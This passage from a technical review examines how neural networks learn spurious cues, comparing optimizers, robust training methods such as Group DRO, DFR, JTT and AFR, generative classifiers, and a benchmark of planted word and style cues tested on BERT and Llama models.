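| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang's explanation is shortcut saturation. A network quickly learns a highly predictive cue, and its error falls almost to zero on matched examples, where the cue predicts the right label. Most of the remaining learning signal then comes from mismatched examples, where the cue predicts the wrong one. By the end of training with a 90% cue, the signal from mismatched examples was about 17 times as strong as that from matched ones in the largest transformer. But it was also close to 9 times as strong in the smallest transformer, which never learned more than the cue, so a strong signal is not enough for a network to learn the true rule. They suggest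 that the second layer provides the capacity to learn this rule alongside the cue, but acknowledge that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

Saturation suppresses the core feature in the XOR proof but is supposed to help the network learn it here. The two accounts are compatible because the proof assumes that mismatched examples become vanishingly rare, while here they stay at 10%.

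This result is harder to reconcile with the delays in the Boolean experiments, but the settings differ in two important ways. Chou and Hoang reused a fixed set of 16,384 training examples, and their largest transformer never found the rule when the cue was uninformative, so those runs failed to learn the task rather than falling for a shortcut. Their cue is also part of the task, since the largest number is one of the five in the sum, and learning whether it is odd may give the network part of the solution. In the Boolean data, the cue and the core feature use separate bits.

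The benefit is also fragile. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the largest transformer succeeded in every run even with an uninformative cue. On a harder version, where the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, a one-layer transformer did better than any two-layer transformer. When the researchers increased the penalty on large weights, 15 of the 21 successful runs with the largest transformer and a 90% cue later went back to the shortcut. These results give no reason to unbalance real training data on purpose.

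### The choice of optimizer

The training algorithm also affects how strongly a network is biased toward simple patterns. SGD changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the parameter changed. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each change by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradient. Parameters with small gradients can then change almost as fast as those with large ones, which should help the network learn features that SGD learns slowly.

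Vasudeva and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained on clusters of points that are best separated by a bent line. Ordinary gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only one of the two informative dimensions, whereas a simplified form of Adam used both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified measure of error.

Three-layer networks were trained on the Boolean data with a staircase core function of degree 8 and a one-bit cue with a predictivity of 0.9. Their last layer was then retrained to see what the networks had encoded. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the core feature scored 0.87 with Adam and 0.51 with SGD, and the cue scored 0.36 with Adam and 0.78 with SGD. Qiu and colleagues used SGD in their work on this kind of data, so their findings may overstate how long cues persist in networks trained with Adam.

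In larger networks, Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. It also did better on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, but its worst-group accuracy there was only 14%, compared with 1% for SGD.

In all these experiments, the cue was simpler than the core feature. An algorithm that learns complex features better may also learn complex cues better, so the results do not show that Adam protects against subtle cues.

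### Learning a weak cue from a few hard examples

A cue can be weak because it is rare, like the eyeglasses on 10% of the men in the photographs that Mulchandani and Kim used. To find out how networks learn such cues, they drew a line through the centre of 100 training images from one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The marked images made up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. The researchers then added the same line to test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the class that had the line in training.

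The result depended almost entirely on which 100 images carried the line. Before adding any lines, the researchers ranked the images by how badly a network did on them early in training. The network misclassified almost none of the test images when they put the line in the 100 easiest images, and nearly all of them when they put it in the 100 hardest. Making the line larger did not change the result for the easy images.

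The network trained with the line in easy images relied on it at first but stopped as training went on, while the reliance of the network trained with the line in hard images stayed the same or grew. A likely reason is that the network can eventually classify an easy image from its core feature, which leaves little error for the line to remove. Hard images keep producing errors, which the line reliably reduces. So a cue can be much more useful in training than its predictivity across the whole data set suggests.

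The photographs of men and women gave similar results. Removing a few of the hardest pictures of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing 97% of the easiest made no difference. These experiments used standard image networks rather than toy models. However, the line was artificial, and early error is only a rough measure of how hard an image is.

A network may keep relying on a rare cue even after further training without the examples that contained it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* describes an attempt to erase such cues by deleting those examples and training for another 70 epochs, as many as in the original training. On all three data sets, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

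## What robust training methods protect against

Robust training methods are meant to stop a model from relying on spurious cues. Most need some information about the cue. Some require people to label it in the training data, others infer it from a network's mistakes, and some methods for text try to remove it from the input. These methods work well when their assumptions about the cue hold, but a subtle cue can violate each assumption.

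### Adversarial robustness is a different property

The word "robust" also describes classifiers that withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses in order to cause an error. The usual defence, adversarial training, minimizes the average over the training examples of

max ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), over all changes δ of size at most ε

Here x is the input, y its label, θ the network's parameters and ℓ the loss, a measure of error. Adversarial training doesn't change the link between cue and label in the training data. Moving a bird from a forest to a lake changes most of the pixels by far more than ε allows, so a network could withstand every permitted perturbation and still classify the bird by its background. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) cites earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not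 carry over to these broader changes in the data. Adversarial training might reduce reliance on a very faint cue, such as compression traces, but only if a change smaller than ε can remove it.

### Methods that need labels for the cue

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss on the worst group:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of [average of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the training examples in g]

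Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, so on Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest. Group DRO therefore guards against any change in how common the listed groups are.

Group DRO's objective does little by itself for a network large enough to memorize its training data, because a loss near zero on every training example is also near zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious cue was gender. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a strong penalty on large parameters, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

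Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which for CelebA means labeling 162,770 photographs. People can't label cues they can't see, such as the frequency patterns in images that influence classifiers (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024, *Out of Spuriousity*). Labels for the wrong cue don't help either, since giving more weight to one background group would not make a network rely less on a photographer's signature.

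Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), developed by Kirichenko and colleagues, needs far fewer group labels. It takes a normally trained network and replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples, with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that retraining the last layer works by reducing the weight on the neurons that learned the spurious cue.

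DFR can only reweight features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit with images that paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a harder picture. The harder picture determined the label, and the digit was the spurious cue. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the label from the harder picture with high accuracy if that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Networks can also lose information before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) showed that retraining on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

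Texture, which is spread over the whole image, also proved hard to remove this way. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a network trained on ImageNet classified it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% after retraining the last layer and to 60.3% after training the whole network.

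A list of groups can also be incomplete. Suppose ordinary training produces a classifier with error rates of 5%, 15% and 10% on three equally common groups, and the only alternative has error rates of 8%, 8% and 40%. If the list omits the third group, Group DRO selects the alternative because its worst error on the listed groups is 8% instead of 15%. This choice raises the error on the third group from 10% to 40%.

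Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any set of two or more groups contains at least one whose omission either leaves Group DRO with no advantage over ordinary training or allows a solution that is worse for the omitted group. But not every omission does harm. They also tested classifiers of toxic comments, where the cue is the mention of a demographic group. With labels only for comments that mention Black people, Group DRO reached 66.7% on the worst of all the demographic groups and DFR reached 66.5%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. Mentions of different groups may be similar enough that protection against one extends to others. There is less reason to expect this of unrelated cues, such as a background and a signature.

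### Inferring the groups from a network's mistakes

Some methods avoid labelling the training data by looking for examples that a first network gets wrong. If the network has learned the background, these should mostly be birds on the wrong background. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Just Train Twice*, works in two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time, and collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set.
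2. Train a second network from the start, repeating each example in the error set many times.

On Waterbirds, JTT's error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Replacing each example in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed worst-group accuracy. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the balance of the groups, with little effect from which examples it selects within each group.

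Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, doesn't need to stop the first network early. It trains that network fully on 80% of the data and then retrains only the last layer on the other 20%. Each of these held-out examples gets a weight proportional to

exp(−γ·p) / (number of held-out examples in its class)

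where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label and γ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. At γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 63 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.99. This setting gave the mismatched birds 46% of the total weight on Waterbirds, although they are only 5% of the images. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

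The table gives worst-group accuracies that Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues collected for the main methods. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation such as "never", which often appears when the sentences contradict each other. CivilComments is the collection of toxic and harmless comments.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
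|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| DFR | Last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | All training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT and AFR perform almost as well as methods that train on group labels, but they still need those labels to tune settings such as the length of training. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below the table's figures for ordinary training. A small number of labels can be enough, as JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images, but someone must still know which cue to label.

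Gourabathina and colleagues offer evidence that tuning can sometimes work without group labels. Their method, MARLA, gives more weight to examples on which a trained network has low confidence. It then corrects the network's output using only the few feature directions along which those examples vary most. When tuned for worst-class accuracy without group labels, MARLA had a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. These two data sets suit this kind of tuning because their smallest groups, waterbirds on land and blond men, belong to the rarer class.

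Both AFR and MARLA need held-out data in which the cue sometimes gives the wrong label. If the cue gives the right label for every held-out example, a network that relies on it makes no mistakes that could be used to infer the groups.

Even when the first network makes mistakes, they may not identify the groups well enough. In CelebA, the worst group is 14 times smaller than the second worst, and AFR could not balance the two. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues then trained a separate network to find the best possible weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance them either. Retraining the last layer with weights based on the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 86%.

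### When early mistakes do not reveal the cue

JTT relies on the first network learning the cue before the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested this assumption with their Boolean data. In the parity version, where the network learns the cue first, early mistakes correspond closely to the mismatched examples. In the staircase version, where it learns both features at once, an early mistake may mean either the cue was misleading or the network had not yet learned enough of the core feature.

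They measured success with the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples that are both mismatched and in the error set, divided by the number that are mismatched, in the error set, or both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are mismatched. A network that follows only the cue gets those 100 wrong and no others, for a score of 1. A network that has partly learned both features might get 60 mismatched and 90 matched examples wrong. The score is then 60/190, or 0.32, and 90 of the 150 examples that JTT repeats would strengthen the network's reliance on the cue.

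On the staircase data, the best score stayed below 0.5 for both JTT and SPARE, a method that groups examples by clustering a network's early outputs. The same happened with joined images when the cue and the core feature were both hard. But a low score isn't decisive by itself. JTT worked well on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues' figures imply a score of only 0.3, with about 120 mismatched images in an error set of about 260. It worked partly because many of the other images were waterbirds on water, which belong to the rarer class. On the harder data, however, repeating the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy, which is more telling than the low scores.

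This counterexample matters for subtle cues because when a cue is about as complex as the task, the network is unlikely to go through a distinct early phase in which it relies only on the cue. AFR avoids having to choose when to stop training the first network, but it still assumes that low confidence indicates mismatched examples.

Le and colleagues try to avoid relying on a network's mistakes. Their method, PRUSC, clusters a fully trained network's internal features and then extracts a smaller network that no longer separates examples of the same class by cluster. In a network trained to recognize blond hair, the clusters corresponded closely to gender, age and beards, although the training data had no labels for these. The method assumes that examples with the same cue have similar internal features, so a weak cue that the network uses only for a few hard examples might not form a cluster.

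### Selecting the words a prediction may use

In rationale methods for text, a selector picks some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. In the basic version, both learn to reduce prediction errors while keeping the selection short. This objective doesn't distinguish "delicious" from a planted word like "honestly", since either can help predict a good review.

A2R, from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), addresses a different weakness, which arises when the selector starts with poor words. The predictor adapts to those words, so switching to others then improves its predictions little. A2R adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each word weighted by the selector's attention, and trains the two predictors to agree. This helps the selector move on from poor initial words,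 but it can still select a planted word that predicts the label well.

Causal rationalization deals with spurious cues more directly. The method in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) selects words that are necessary and sufficient for the label. A word is necessary if changing it would change the label, and sufficient if its presence would produce the label. The method has to estimate these effects from training texts in which the cue and the real evidence usually occur together.

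Both methods assume that the selected words can exclude the cue. That is plausible when the cue is a word like "honestly", but not when it is writing style. In the phrase "remarkable equilibrium on the palate", the same words express approval and formality, so a selector cannot keep the opinion and discard the style.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Most tests of these methods involve a single known cue, but real data usually contains several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a set of pictures for testing whether a classifier can tell city cars from country cars. The background and an extra object beside the car both usually matched the label. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other. The paper reports similar trade-offs in networks trained on ImageNet, where the cues included textures, backgrounds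 and watermarks.

The learning-signal calculation for the Boolean data suggests a reason. A strong cue weakens the signal for other features, so removing it restores the signal for the core feature and for every other spurious cue. If a second cue is easier to learn than the core feature, the network may switch to it. Worst-group accuracy on the first cue could then improve without the network learning the task any better.

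### When finding the core feature is computationally feasible

Some spurious cues may be hard for any practical method to remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The core features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the spurious cues relate to it differently from one environment to another. The learner has to work out which features are core and which are spurious.

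They construct data in which one core direction is hidden among many features, and the cue is

W = μ·Y + noise

where Y is the label and μ differs between environments. An exhaustive search can find the core direction from a manageable number of examples. It scores each candidate by how well it predicts the label and subtracts a penalty if its link to the label varies between environments. But the search takes exponential time. The researchers prove that any fast algorithm for this task would also solve a pattern-finding problem that they assume to be hard.

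The computation needed for such a search grows quickly with the number of features. There are 4,845 ways to choose four core features from 20, and about 65 million ways to choose them from 200. On artificial data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

The proof relies on an unproven assumption and concerns the worst case. It shows that fast methods could fail even when the data contains enough information, but it doesn't show that cues such as writing style or compression cause this failure. The researchers also describe conditions under which fast methods work, for example when simple correlations with the label stay stable for core features but vary for spurious ones. They judge that Waterbirds and CelebA roughly meet this condition, but that data with subtler changes across many features may not. Success on these benchmarks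 is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle harder cues.

The variety of the environments also matters. For a simpler linear model with normally distributed noise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number that are core, E the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the cue's link to the label varies between them. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed. If the link is the same in every environment, no amount of data can distinguish the cue from a core feature.

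Better data can matter more than a better algorithm. In an experiment on Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 84% accuracy on the worst group after researchers removed the bias shared by all the environments, while Group DRO reached only 79% when that bias was strong. However, removing the bias requires knowing what it is.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

Generative classifiers are the best evidence that a method can avoid shortcuts without any information about them. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and picks the label with the largest value of

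p(x | y) · p(y)

For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to a picture, removes it once for each label as if that label were correct, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. For text, a classifier picks the label that makes the sequence of words most probable.

Once an ordinary classifier can predict the label from the background, it has little left to learn from, but a generative classifier must also model the bird because the bird is part of the picture. On CivilComments, the learning signal from comments that fit the spurious pattern quickly vanished in an ordinary classifier but persisted in a generative one.

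The researchers trained every model from scratch and tuned it without group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy for every dataset except Camelyon, a set of tissue images, for which it shows accuracy on images from a new hospital. The test images in FMoW, a set of satellite images, come from a different period than the training images. The alternatives were JTT, a related method that also learns from errors, and a version of DFR that balanced only the classes.

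| Data set | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The Camelyon result is the most relevant to subtle cues, because hospitals differ in how they stain slides and collect samples, and a tester could easily overlook these differences. The generative classifiers' advantage doesn't seem to come from network size, since larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. It also doesn't seem to come from better general knowledge of the input. On CivilComments, teaching an ordinary classifier to model the text without regard to the label left its worst-group accuracy at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for a generative classifier.

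In practice, the generative classifier's gains over other methods are smaller than they look. AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds when it used an ImageNet-pretrained network and group labels for tuning, compared with 79.4% for the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. Diffusion classifiers also have to process each image many times for every possible label, which the researchers say currently takes too much computation for practical use.

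Generative classifiers can still rely on a spurious cue if the core feature is noisy. One experiment compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, a discriminative one, on artificial data. The core feature was the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the cue matched the label 90% of the time. At σ = 0.15, the generative classifier gave the cue almost no weight after just 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both on average and on examples where the cue did not match the label.

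Linear discriminant analysis relies more on the cue when the core feature is noisy. With unlimited data, a typical core value adds 2/σ² to the score for the correct label, where σ is the noise level, and the cue adds or subtracts 4.4. At σ = 0.15, the core feature adds 89, far more than the cue. At σ = 0.6, it adds only 5.6, and the classifier gets about 37% of mismatched examples wrong, compared with 5% for a rule that uses only the core feature. Generative classifiers thus favour the most consistent features, which may not be the core ones. For example, a writing style that runs through every sentence of a review could be more consistent than the reviewer's opinion.

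## Seven kinds of text cue tested on ordinary, large and robust models

Models don't necessarily rely on writing style more than on a planted word, even though style runs through a whole text and is hard to remove. A fair comparison requires planting both in the same kind of text, with the same link to the label. Zhou and colleagues attempted this by testing BERT, three Llama language models and three robust training methods on a benchmark of seven kinds of cue. BERT dates from 2018 and the Llama models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are more useful for comparing cues than for judging current models.

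### The seven cues

The benchmark uses three data sets. The first is a set of Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. The second is Go Emotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion, from which the researchers kept four labels of rising intensity: neutral, amusement, joy and excitement. The third is a set of beer reviews with one of four ratings for palate, which is mainly how the beer feels in the mouth.

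| Cue | Data | Goes with high labels | Goes with low labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | Yelp, Go Emotions | The word "honestly" | No such word |
| Synonym | Yelp, Go Emotions | One of 15 phrases, such as "to be frank" | No such phrase |
| Category | Yelp, Go Emotions | An opening sentence that names a country as the place of writing | The same sentence with a city |
| Register | Yelp, Go Emotions | Formal language | Casual language |
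| Author style | Yelp, Go Emotions | Shakespeare | Hemingway |
| Concept occurrence | Beer | A passage about aroma | A passage about appearance |
| Concept correlation | Beer | Praise for the aroma | Complaints about the aroma |

For the category cue, the test sets use countries and cities that never appear in training, so memorizing names does not help a model use the cue. For the style cues, another language model, Llama2-70b, rewrote the texts. For concept occurrence, the researchers joined each palate review to a passage about aroma or appearance from another review, favourable or not. For concept correlation, they added only aroma passages whose rating matched the palate rating.

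### Planting "honestly"

The researchers first deleted "honestly" wherever it already occurred. They then inserted it at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, with a probability that depends on the star rating r and a strength λ between 0 and 1:

training: P("honestly" | r) = λ × (r − 1)/4

anti-test: P("honestly" | r) = (5 − r)/4

They varied λ only in training. Both test sets use the full strength.

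| Stars | Training, λ = 1 | Training, λ = 0.6 | Anti-test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The best rule based on the word alone is to predict five stars when it is present and one star when it is absent. If all five ratings are equally common, this rule is right (1 + λ)/5 of the time. The cue's predictivity is therefore 40% at λ = 1 and 32% at λ = 0.6, compared with 20% for random guessing and 95% for the Waterbirds background.

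At λ = 1, however, every five-star training review contains the word and no one-star review does. The anti-test set reverses this pattern. A classifier that had learned the training probabilities exactly would rule out the correct answer for every one-star and five-star review in that set, so it could not score above 60%. Some of the gap at λ = 1 therefore comes from justified use of the training data, which Hermann and colleagues subtract in their measure of shortcut bias. Llama2-7B scored 67.3% on this anti-test set, so it relied on the word less than the training data warranted.

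Most of the other cues follow the same scheme, with formal language or a country in place of the word. For data with four labels, the probabilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Concept correlation is much more predictive, because at λ = 1 the aroma rating always equals the palate rating. A model could therefore get every training label right without reading about the palate. In the anti-test set, the two ratings are always two steps apart.

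### The gaps

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy and macro F1. The F1 score for one class rewards a model for finding the texts in that class without assigning too many others to it:

F1 = 2 × correct guesses / (texts in the class + guesses for the class)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The table gives the macro F1 gap at λ = 1 for each model. CR stands for causal rationalization.

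| Data and cue | BERT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, single term | 0.310 | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.208 | 0.309 |
| Yelp, synonym | 0.203 | 0.059 | 0.142 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.153 | 0.219 |
| Yelp, category | 0.334 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.289 |
| Yelp, register | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.251 | 0.320 | 0.103 | 0.200 |
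| Yelp, author style | 0.334 | 0.054 | 0.134 | 0.084 | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.316 |
| Go Emotions, single term | 0.481 | 0.320 | 0.110 | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.308 | 0.450 |
| Go Emotions, synonym | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.448 |
| Go Emotions, category | 0.427 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Go Emotions, register | 0.491 | 0.359 | 0.367 | 0.315 | 0.289 | 0.185 | 0.490 |
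| Go Emotions, author style | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.340 | 0.367 | 0.316 | 0.232 | 0.426 |
| Beer, concept occurrence | 0.128 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.188 | 0.060 | 0.153 |
| Beer, concept correlation | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.226 | 0.165 | 0.212 | 0.222 |

BERT relied on every cue. On Go Emotions, with "honestly" as the cue, its accuracy fell from 91.4% on the normal test set to 20.3% on the anti-test set. The Llama models mostly had smaller drops, but the size of the drop varied widely between cues. On Go Emotions, Llama3-8B's score dropped by only 0.011 when the cue was a country or city, compared with 0.315 for register and 0.367 for author style. It classified 17.6% of the author-style anti-test set correctly.

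AFR, which retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on low-confidence examples, had gaps close to BERT's on most cues. One likely reason is that when λ = 1, the training data contain no counterexamples at the extremes, such as one-star reviews with "honestly", so AFR has none to give more weight to.

### Figures that do not add up

The largest gap in the table, 0.562 for Llama2-13B on Yelp, is for the most obvious cue, but it is probably an error. If correct, it would be a striking counterexample to the idea that large models resist simple cues. On the normal test set, where half of the reviews contain "honestly", the model was right 72.7% of the time. Even if it got every review containing the word right, its correct answers on the other reviews made up 22.7% of the test set. Those reviews are also in the unmodified test set, so its accuracy there should be at least about 23%, but the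 reported figure is 17.6%. The spreadsheet error "#DIV/0!" appears in place of the variance between runs, which suggests that there was only one run. At λ = 0.8 the gap was 0.025.

The Llama models' macro F1 scores on Yelp are also unreliable. Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 61.0% on the register anti-test set but a macro F1 of only 0.395. With five equally common ratings, an accuracy of 61% implies a macro F1 of at least 0.47. The researchers read each rating from the model's text output, so the model probably sometimes gave a number outside the scale. A single such answer could count as a sixth class with an F1 of zero, which would lower the average by a sixth. The gap in accuracy for this cue was 0.086, about a third of the gap in macro F1.

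Accuracy is therefore the better measure for the Llama models on Yelp. Llama3-8B lost 1 to 6 points of accuracy on the three word cues and 9 to 10 on the two style cues. The style cues still caused larger drops, but the drops were modest for both kinds of cue.

### Do models resist obvious cues and fail on subtle ones?

On Go Emotions, Llama2-7B's score fell by 0.320 with the single-word cue, slightly more than with the author-style cue. This result, from Zhou and colleagues, contradicts their opening suggestion that simple planted cues are unlikely to affect sophisticated language models.

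The gaps also don't generally grow as the cue becomes less obvious. The synonym cue, a set of fifteen interchangeable phrases, is harder to spot than one repeated word, yet its gap was smaller in 12 of 14 comparisons. This may be because the synonyms are harder for a model to learn. The Go Emotions training set has only 1,619 texts, so each phrase appears just a few dozen times, and the model has to learn that the phrases go together.

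Across the seven models and two data sets, style cues did more harm on average than word cues in 8 of 14 cases. For the three Llama models on Go Emotions, the average gap was between 0.05 and 0.14 for word cues and about 0.34 for style cues. For BERT on Yelp, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.28 for word cues and 0.27 for style cues.

The results at lower strengths support the claim better. The table shows macro F1 gaps on Go Emotions. At each λ, all five cues have the same statistical link to the labels.

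| Cue | BERT, λ = 1 | BERT, 0.8 | BERT, 0.6 | Llama3-8B, λ = 1 | Llama3-8B, 0.8 | Llama3-8B, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | 0.481 | 0.202 | 0.048 | 0.229 | 0.170 | 0.062 |
| Synonym | 0.337 | 0.096 | 0.041 | 0.191 | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| Category | 0.427 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| Register | 0.491 | 0.204 | 0.116 | 0.315 | 0.222 | 0.143 |
| Author style | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.162 | 0.367 | 0.236 | 0.135 |

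With the correlation at full strength, BERT relied on "honestly" about as much as on author style. At λ = 0.6, the gap for author style was more than three times the gap for "honestly". Real correlations are rarely perfect, so the comparison at λ = 0.6 is probably more relevant to practice than the headline figures.

The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of the input, on BERT's Yelp predictions. "Honestly" added an average of 1.58 to the score for five stars, compared with 0.33 for a synonym and 0.19 for a country name. Yet BERT's gap was slightly larger for countries than for "honestly". A single word's SHAP score is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a cue does, and it would be even less useful for a style that affects every word.

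### Why A2R ignores one cue and depends on another

A2R classifies a text from a few selected sentences. On Yelp, it lost only 0.004 on the category cue but 0.362 on author style, more than any other model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its selector can drop the sentence that names a country or city. Author style remains in whichever sentences it selects. A2R's gap for "honestly" was in between, at 0.098. The word appears in just one sentence, but that sentence may also contain the reviewer's opinion.

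The beer reviews cast doubt on this explanation. A2R lost 0.188 on concept occurrence, more than any other model, even though the passages about aroma and appearance are also separate from the palate review and a sentence selector should be able to leave them out. Leaving out whole sentences helps only if the selector can identify the irrelevant ones, and a comment on a beer's smell looks much more like evidence about its quality than a place name does.

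A2R's small size could also explain the category result. It has only 2 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, so it may have failed to learn the difference between countries and cities, or memorized the names in the training set. Either would produce a gap near zero, since the test sets use new names. Testing A2R on the training names would separate memorization from real resistance.

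With author style as the cue, A2R's accuracy was 16.1% on the Yelp anti-test set, below the 20% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was only 48.7% on the normal test set, so it seems to have learned little besides the style.

### What the rewriting changed

Inserting "honestly" leaves the rest of a review intact, but rewriting the review in the style of Shakespeare may change the attitude it expresses. Zhou and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to rate how well the rewritten texts preserved the original attitude, on a scale where 5 meant 100% similar and 4 meant 75%. The Shakespearean texts scored 4.12 on Yelp and 4.20 on Go Emotions. The researchers consider these scores very high, but 75% similarity is low when the task is to distinguish four stars from five. They acknowledge that the correct label may have shifted for middling reviews, but say this does not affect their conclusions. It could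 still affect the size of the gaps, because the normal and anti-test sets put different reviews into each style, so the shifts may not cancel out.

Llama3-8B's results on Go Emotions show that rewriting texts in authors' styles removed useful evidence of the emotion. After training on rewritten texts, the model scored 74.8% on the normal test set and 84.0% on the original texts, even though the style cue could help only on the normal test set. The style gap may be large partly because the rewriting made the emotion harder to recognize, which left the model more dependent on the cue.

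This objection is weaker for register. Llama3-8B scored 88.4% on formal and casual rewrites and 87.4% on the originals, so the rewriting seems to have done little harm to accuracy. The register gap was still larger than any of the word gaps, including at λ = 0.6. Register is therefore better evidence than author style that models rely on diffuse cues. A cleaner experiment would be to plant "honestly" in texts that had already gone through the same rewriting.

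Other differences are harder to adjust for. On Yelp, the models had 4,500 training reviews for the style cues and 9,500 for the word cues. The Go Emotions test set has only 680 texts, and results varied between runs. For Llama3-8B's register gap of 0.315, the reported variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the difference from the author style gap of 0.367 is too small to be meaningful. On Go Emotions, BERT trained for 15 passes through the data, while the Llama models trained for four, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Comparisons between cues within one model are therefore more reliable than comparisons between BERT and Llama.

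### Later tests of style and sentence structure

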